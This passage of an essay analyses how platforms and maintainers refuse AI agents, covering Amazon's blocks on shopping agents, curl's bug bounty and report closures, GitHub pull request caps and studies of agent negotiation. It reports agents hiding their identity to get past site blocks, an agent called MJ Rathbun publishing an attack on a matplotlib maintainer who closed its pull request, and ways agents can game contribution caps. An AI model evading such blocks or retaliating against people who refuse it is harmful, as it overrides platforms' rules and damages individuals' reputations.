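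Courts have also let cases against other alleged scrapers continue. Koenig (2026), in *Legit Purpose, Int'l Home Can't Stop Reddit Scraping Claims*, reports that a New York judge largely refused to dismiss Reddit's suit against Oxylabs, a Lithuanian company that allegedly collected data for Perplexity. The judge saw no reason to excuse Oxylabs just because its service also has legitimate uses.

Platforms can put up technical blocks without a court's permission. Amazon blocked Muse in September despite the August ruling. Muse has no user-agent string of its own, and Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* notes that, according to Meta, Muse's browsing appears as the user's own activity. Amazon evidently found another way to recognize it.

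### Security, choice and advertising

Amazon's case for control is partly about security. An agent that shops for someone has that person's full access to the account. Educated Guesswork, a technology blog, points out that users must place a huge amount of trust in it. Amazon says Muse can open account pages and order histories and appears to store login details. If the agent doesn't identify itself, Amazon can't tell whether a third party is handling its customers' data, and it may struggle to trace the source of a mistaken order or a stolen password.

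Meta replies that Muse can use passwords and payment details without seeing them and that it asks the user to confirm purchases. Another agent has to approve everything that Muse sends to the internet. These precautions may be good, but Amazon can't easily check them from outside. According to CNA's *Perplexity AI's Comet browser snoops on users who shut off tracking feature*, Comet users sued Perplexity in November 2026, alleging that the browser recorded which sites they visited even after they switched this off. No court has yet ruled on the allegation.

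Amazon also argues that a company buying on someone's behalf should respect a seller's decision not to take part, as food delivery apps and online travel agents do. Its own Buy for Me service, which buys from other companies' websites, identifies itself and lets brands opt out.

Perplexity presents the dispute as one about users' freedom to choose their tools. A shopper may use a friend or a browser extension to compare prices, and it isn't obvious why an AI assistant needs the shop's consent. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, supported Perplexity in court, as did Mozilla and others. EFF argues that users operate the Assistant, so Perplexity itself doesn't access Amazon. If shops could use an anti-hacking law to control which browsers customers use, they could also use it against other tools that help customers.

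Perplexity also argues that Amazon wants to protect its advertising and upselling. The Paypers puts Amazon's advertising revenue at more than $68 billion in 2025, much of which depends on people seeing sponsored products as they browse. An agent that goes straight to the cheapest suitable item may ignore them. Amazon describes the same effect as agents bypassing the personalization on its pages and showing people products that don't reflect their shopping history. Amazon launched its own AI shopping assistant in May 2026, so it also competes with the agents it excludes.

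A platform with a commercial motive for blocking agents may also have valid security concerns. An agreement could partly address both by requiring outside agents to identify themselves, accept security checks and perhaps pay for access. Shopify, which provides online shops for other merchants, has confirmed that Muse can complete purchases through its platform. This suggests that a platform's business model affects how much risk it will accept, but doesn't show that Muse is safe.

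### What the excluded companies changed

So far, operators have responded to bans with more evasion and argument than restraint. The Instagram services kept to the limit for a while and then moved elsewhere. Perplexity reportedly restored Comet's access within a day of Amazon's first barrier, fought the injunction and won the appeal.

According to SC Media, Meta is improving how Muse protects customer data, which would address one of Amazon's objections. Meta may have planned the improvements before the block, and they don't make Muse identify itself.

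LinkedIn removed Artisan, a company that sells AI sales agents, and reportedly reinstated it later. If Artisan had to make its agents less aggressive to return, this would be a good example of an effective ban. If the two companies settled some other complaint, the case shows only that LinkedIn can exclude a firm that depends on it. A temporary ban has an advantage over a permanent one because the excluded company can still gain by changing its behaviour.

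### Aggression or commercial threat

Instagram's limits in 2017 clearly targeted aggression. The researchers based them on how active ordinary people were, and they did not affect an automated account that stayed below the limit. Most of the exclusions on Amazon are different. A person who asks Comet or Muse to find a phone case generates modest traffic and intends to pay. Amazon's public objections concern permission, disclosure and data, not the number of requests the agents make.

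An agent that hides from a site that has asked it to stay away is still aggressive in one respect, because it disregards a stated rule, and Amazon has good grounds to complain about that. But Amazon also turns away agents that identify themselves. Search Engine Journal found that Amazon's robots.txt file closed the whole site to 99 named agents and crawlers on 22 September 2026, including Google's shopping agent. If those agents act with restraint, they leave and earn nothing.

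An agent on Amazon's list does better by hiding if it has any chance of getting through, unless the penalty for hiding is severe. The same is true on pages where Cloudflare blocks declared agents by default. The August ruling made a severe penalty less likely for operators whose agents run in the user's own browser.

Amazon therefore seems to exclude agents that threaten its business or lack permission more consistently than agents that behave aggressively. It may be entitled to refuse agents for those reasons, and outsiders can't tell how much weight it gives to security. But to encourage restraint, it would have to admit some agents that follow its rules. It could start by requiring agents to identify themselves and let sellers opt out, as its own Buy for Me service already does, and suspend those that don't comply.

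## Refusal by people and by other agents

A platform needs detectors, terms of service or lawyers to keep an agent out, but a person who receives an unwanted request can just say no. The agent usually loses only that one opportunity. Reading the request still takes the person's time, so an agent that writes faster than people can read does harm even if everyone turns it down. Open-source software projects ran into this problem early because they accept reports and code from strangers.

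### The end of curl's bug bounty

curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, in *The pressure*, puts the number of installations at perhaps thirty billion. Its maintainers, the people who look after the code and decide what goes into it, therefore take reports of security flaws very seriously. From April 2019 the project offered a bug bounty, a reward for each confirmed flaw. Researchers found 87 of them and earned over $100,000 in total.

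In the bounty's early years, more than 15 per cent of reports described a real flaw. In 2025 the share fell below 5 per cent as people sent in what Stenberg calls AI slop, worthless reports written with language models. The maintainers banned and publicly ridiculed people who sent slop, but it kept coming, and they ended the bounty on 31 January 2026.

Stenberg suspected that the bounty money was a big part of the problem. It can't have been the whole explanation, because other open-source projects that paid bounties, such as Ruby and Rails, saw no comparable increase.

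Removing a reward also hurts careful reporters. The average payment was about $1,150 per confirmed flaw, so ending the bounty cost a careful reporter who was right half the time about $575 per report in expected payment, and a careless one who was right one time in twenty about $57. With a $60 submission fee, the careful reporter would still have expected to gain $515 per report, while the careless one would have expected a small loss. Stenberg considered a fee but rejected it for the time being because he expected trouble with international payments and refunds, and thought it would keep out some people with real findings.

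Reports fell at first, but the project had also moved its reporting from HackerOne, which manages bounty programmes, to GitHub, where developers share code. Stenberg couldn't tell which change caused the fall. curl returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without a reward. By 11 April 2026, according to Stenberg's weekly notes, reports were arriving at a little over double the 2025 rate.

By then most of the reports were good. Stenberg (2026) writes in *High-Quality Chaos* that slop was no longer a problem, although almost every report showed signs of AI. A published summary of *High-Quality Chaos* puts the share of confirmed reports at 15 to 16 per cent, about the same as before 2025. When asked what curl had done to improve the reports, Stenberg answered, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed".

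So the recovery is not evidence that removing the bounty made reporters behave better. It also shows that the acceptance rate doesn't have to fall when volume rises. Twice as many reports, each at least three times as likely to be right, contain at least six times as many real flaws.

The maintainers still found this exhausting, because each real flaw needs a fix and a public announcement, and very few reporters help with either. By May, curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. Reports can reach this volume without any reporter being aggressive. If 300 people each show ordinary diligence by asking an agent to check curl once and report what it finds, the project gets almost a report a day for a year, and a limit on reports per person would not stop any of them.

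The maintainers refused all vulnerability reports in July 2026. Stenberg's *What the bliss taught us* (2026) describes almost immediate relief. Only one person tried to get around the closure, by writing to Stenberg's private address, and Stenberg ignored the email. Paying customers still received support. Stenberg was also on the security teams of a few other projects, which kept accepting reports that month, and the flow of reports to them hardly slowed.

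The closure worked because it applied to everyone, but that also meant it could block valid reports. On 15 September a researcher at Anthropic, using the company's new scanning tool, reported one of the worst flaws in curl in years. If she had found it in July, the closure would have shut her out along with the people sending slop.

Since 26 October, the project has asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public, where volunteers can help to assess them. In *Scrutinize our assessments*, Stenberg explains how outsiders can challenge the maintainers' verdicts. He expects each report to take as much work as before but hopes that more people will share it. Public reporting also lets attackers learn about minor flaws sooner, which increases the risk to curl's users.

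### An agent that attacked a maintainer

In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a pull request (a proposed code change) with a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, one of the project's maintainers, closed the request without merging it because the project had reserved the task for human beginners.

Shambaugh, in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, writes that matplotlib required a human in the loop for new code. He had spent longer describing the task than it would have taken him to do it, because he wanted a newcomer to learn from it. The refusal was therefore based on the contributor being an AI agent, and a restrained agent would have received the same answer.

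The agent responded by publishing a 1,100-word attack on him. According to a copy on Longterm Wiki, the agent accused him of gatekeeping and listed similar improvements he had contributed himself.

The attack did not get the change accepted. The maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile and varied too much between machines to accept from anyone. But about a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw sided with the agent, mostly where people had followed a link to its post rather than to his account or the original discussion. Retaliation can be effective even if it fails the first time, because a maintainer who has watched this happen to a colleague may hesitate before refusing the next agent.

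The agent itself lost very little. Shambaugh's follow-up, *Forensics and More Fallout*, reconstructs 59 hours of continuous activity and places the attack eight hours in. Afterwards, the agent kept submitting code to other projects. Its post *The Complexity of Community* (2026) lists a contribution to a project called DeepChem among its next steps, but notes that it might be better to wait "until the dust settles".

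Shambaugh argues that concern for their reputations restrains people and newspapers because the public knows whom to blame. Nobody could trace this agent to a person, and its owner could edit or copy it at will. He wants rules that let people trace an agent to whoever runs it and that make that person liable.

The owner eventually came forward anonymously. According to Longterm Wiki's copy of Shambaugh's later account, the owner called the agent a social experiment but did not explain why it kept running for six days after the attack. The agent had meanwhile written that its owner had told it to stop wasting effort on arguments with maintainers. Shambaugh considers that comment too confused to rely on. If it is true, the public criticism reached the one person who could change the agent's instructions, but only after the harm was done.

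### Acceptance rates and the cap on open requests

Maintainers turn down agents' code more often than people's. *The Rise of AI Teammates* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2025) presents AIDev, a dataset of more than 456,000 pull requests by five coding agents. The agents were often faster than people, and one developer submitted as many pull requests in three days with an agent as in the previous three years, but maintainers accepted a smaller share of the agents' work. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe and colleagues, 2025) found a modest gap. Projects accepted about 84 per cent of the 567 pull requests it studied that were written with Claude Code, compared with about 91 per cent of human ones.

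These figures compare agents with people, not aggressive agents with restrained ones. Agents may receive different tasks from people, and some maintainers may refuse agents' contributions on principle, as matplotlib's did. So a lower acceptance rate for agents doesn't show that maintainers punish them for submitting too much.

An aggressive agent might get more changes accepted than a restrained one even if maintainers reject a larger share of its proposals. Suppose the aggressive agent opens 100 pull requests in a month and maintainers accept 20 per cent, while the restrained agent opens 15 and they accept 80 per cent. The aggressive agent gets 20 changes accepted and the restrained one gets 12. The maintainers also have to read 80 bad proposals from the aggressive agent, compared with three from the restrained one.

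GitHub has given projects several new ways to limit this work in 2026.

| Introduced | What a project can do | Who can still contribute |
|---|---|---|
| February | Turn off pull requests | Nobody, through this channel |
| February | Accept pull requests only from collaborators | People with write access to the code |
| June | Cap each outsider's open pull requests | Everyone, up to the cap; trusted people beyond it |
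| June | Accept issues (bug reports and requests) only from collaborators | People with write access |

The February settings, which GitHub (2026) suggests for projects that want to share code without managing contributions, shut out careful and careless outsiders alike. The cap on open pull requests is a conduct-based defence. An outsider who reaches the cap has to close a pull request, or have one merged, before opening another (GitHub, 2026). GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* states that an agent's pull requests count towards its user's limit, so a user can't get a second allowance just by switching on an agent.

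Suppose the cap is three and the maintainers take five days to decide on each pull request. An outsider can then get at most 18 decisions a month. At a 20 per cent acceptance rate, the aggressive agent gets three or four changes accepted. The restrained agent's 15 pull requests fit under the cap if it spaces them out, and it still gets 12 accepted. Unlike a lower acceptance rate, the cap makes careful work the better strategy, because a weak proposal takes up a place a good one could have used.

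An agent can get around the cap by closing its own pull request and opening another, so the cap limits the length of the queue but not the number of attempts. Draft pull requests don't count towards it, although maintainers can filter them out. The largest gap is that the cap applies to each project separately. If the aggressive agent sends the same kind of work to ten projects, it gets about 36 changes accepted. GitHub admits that the cap doesn't restrain somebody who contributes to hundreds of projects at once, and says it is exploring controls that would.

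How well the cap works is hard to judge. GitHub's announcement quotes a maintainer of AutoGPT, an agent project, who says the cap has made his team want to review pull requests again, and a maintainer of Homebrew, a software installer, who says it keeps the number of pull requests manageable. GitHub chose these testimonials itself, and it gives no figures for acceptance rates or review times before and after the change.

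Some developers dislike the broader controls. Visual Studio Magazine's *New GitHub Switch Limits Repo Issue Creation to Collaborators Only* (2026) quotes one who called the February settings "anti-OSS" (hostile to open-source software) because they keep newcomers out. The developer wanted GitHub to detect pull requests by AI agents and let projects block those instead. Projects that did so could admit human newcomers, but they would block all agents, so a restrained agent would be no better off.

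### More per deal, fewer deals

A maintainer who says no usually loses only time. A negotiator loses more by refusing, because both sides lose if they fail to agree, so a pushy agent can press harder before being refused.

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest test of this, a competition in which participants wrote instructions for negotiating agents. The researchers ran more than 180,000 negotiations between the agents. Warm agents did better on all the main measures. Dominant agents were especially good at claiming value, or securing a larger share of what the two sides had to divide.

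The researchers also analysed the language of the transcripts. Positive wording, gratitude and questions, which they associate with warmth, were correlated with more agreements and better results. Long conversations, which they associate with dominance, more often ended without a deal.

These are correlations, and a skilled participant may have written instructions that were warm but worked for other reasons. Dominance is also not quite the same as aggression, since a restrained agent may bargain hard and an agent can be both warm and firm. But the results show how an agent can win more from each deal and still earn less overall.

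Suppose every deal creates $100 for the two sides to divide. A dominant agent takes $60 per deal but reaches agreement in only 60 of 100 negotiations, so it earns $3,600. A warmer agent takes $50 per deal, reaches agreement in 80, and earns $4,000. A principal who looks only at signed deals would miss the 40 failed negotiations and pick the dominant agent. That agent would need to reach agreement in at least 67 of the 100 negotiations to earn more than the warmer one.

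The aggressive agent could also negotiate with more people. At $36 per attempt, it overtakes the warmer agent after 112 negotiations. Refusal therefore works best when suitable counterparties are scarce. A firm with five possible suppliers can't risk alienating two of them. An agent selling to the general public can move on to the next customer, like the email sender who replaces lost replies with a larger mailing.

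### When the customer is also an agent

Software that negotiates for a customer could be a stricter counterparty than a person, because it can compare a hundred offers without tiring. *Magentic Marketplace*, a 2025 paper by researchers from Microsoft and elsewhere, studied how such agents behave in a simulated market. Some agents looked for services on behalf of customers, and others made offers on behalf of businesses.

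The best models came close to the ideal outcome for customers only when the search results were also ideal, and they did much worse as the market grew. Every model also strongly favoured the first offer it received, so responding quickly gave an estimated 10 to 30 times as much advantage as offering better quality.

A customer's agent that takes the first offer gives up most of its power to refuse. A seller then gains more by replying within a second than by improving its price, and a seller that takes time to check whether it can do the job loses the order. A simple remedy might be for the customer's agent to collect offers for one minute before reading any of them, so that a reply after one second would have no advantage over a reply after fifty. The models in this study date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may compare offers more carefully.

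Comparing offers helps a buyer against a fast seller but not against one that cheats after the deal. To avoid a cheat, the buyer needs to know how the seller treated others. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, a 2024 paper by Vallinder and Hughes, studied a game in which agents could see how their partners had recently behaved. An agent could give up some of its resources so that another gained more than the giver lost.

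Whether agents stayed generous depended on the model. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents earned considerably more than groups of Gemini 1.5 Flash agents, which in turn earned more than groups of GPT-4o agents. When the researchers let agents pay to punish others, the Claude groups did better still, but the other two did not benefit. A public record of conduct therefore sustained generosity only if the agents used it to reward the right partners. These models are now old, and each group consisted of copies of a single model, so the experiment can't show how restrained and aggressive agents would fare in a mixed market.

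The number of possible partners also matters. Suppose an agent has time for 100 dealings and earns 6 units from an honest one or 10 from one in which it cheats. A partner that it has cheated refuses to deal with it again, but partners never talk to each other. With ten partners, an agent that always cheats earns 100 units, while an honest agent earns 600. With 100 partners, the cheating agent earns 1,000 and the honest agent still earns 600. The honest agent earns more as long as there are fewer than 60 partners.

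If the partners share what they know after the first incident, the cheat earns 10 units however large the market is. A shared record therefore limits a cheat's earnings in a large market as memory does in a small one, provided that the cheat can't return under a new name and its victims report honestly. The second condition matters because, as the attack on Shambaugh shows, an agent can publish accusations against a counterparty that has done nothing wrong.

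### When everyone loses the channel

A person has to read what an agent sent before they can refuse that agent in particular. When there is too much to read, they can only refuse everyone, as curl did in July. Aggressive agents then lose access, but so does everyone else, so restrained agents gain no advantage.

The prospect of closure doesn't discourage aggression much either. One agent among a thousand hardly affects whether a project closes its channel, so it gains almost nothing by holding back and may even have a reason to hurry. In the earlier example of repeated dealings, a permanent ban favoured restraint once the detection rate reached about 3.5 per cent per period. If there is also a 10 per cent chance each period that the channel closes for good, whatever any single agent does, future dealings are worth less to every agent and the required detection rate rises to about 11 per cent.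 Closing channels to strangers therefore makes bans on individual offenders a weaker deterrent.

Most current remedies keep the channel open for people the project already knows. curl continued to support its paying customers in July, though Stenberg reports that no worried company signed up for a contract to get the same treatment. On GitHub, maintainers can in effect vouch for trusted contributors by putting them on a bypass list, which exempts them from the pull request cap without giving them write access to the code. Since August, according to GitHub's *Set pull request limits at the organization level* (2026), an organization can manage the cap for all its projects in one place.

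Maintaining such a list by hand takes time, and newcomers aren't on it. GitHub plans to let contributors bypass the cap automatically based on signals such as account age, organization membership or a pull request the project has already merged. Account age is weak evidence because an operator can register hundreds of accounts and wait, while a merged pull request is stronger because a maintainer has judged the work.

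A careless agent also takes longer to get past limits on newcomers. Suppose a project allows newcomers one open pull request at a time, takes five days to decide on each, and lifts the cap after the first acceptance. A restrained agent with an acceptance rate of 80 per cent waits about six days on average. An aggressive agent with a rate of 20 per cent waits 25 days, and has to start again if the project bans it and it returns under a new account. Other people's misconduct still puts honest newcomers at a disadvantage, as it does in Friedman and Resnick's model, but they wait only about a quarter as long as careless ones.

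An aggressive agent could shorten the wait by correcting a spelling mistake, then flood the project once the cap is gone. Maintainers could prevent this by raising the cap in small steps, or by counting only substantial changes, which somebody would again have to read. None of these measures helps a restrained agent at a project that wants no agents. Matplotlib's beginner tasks were meant to teach people, so better conduct by the agent would not have changed the refusal.
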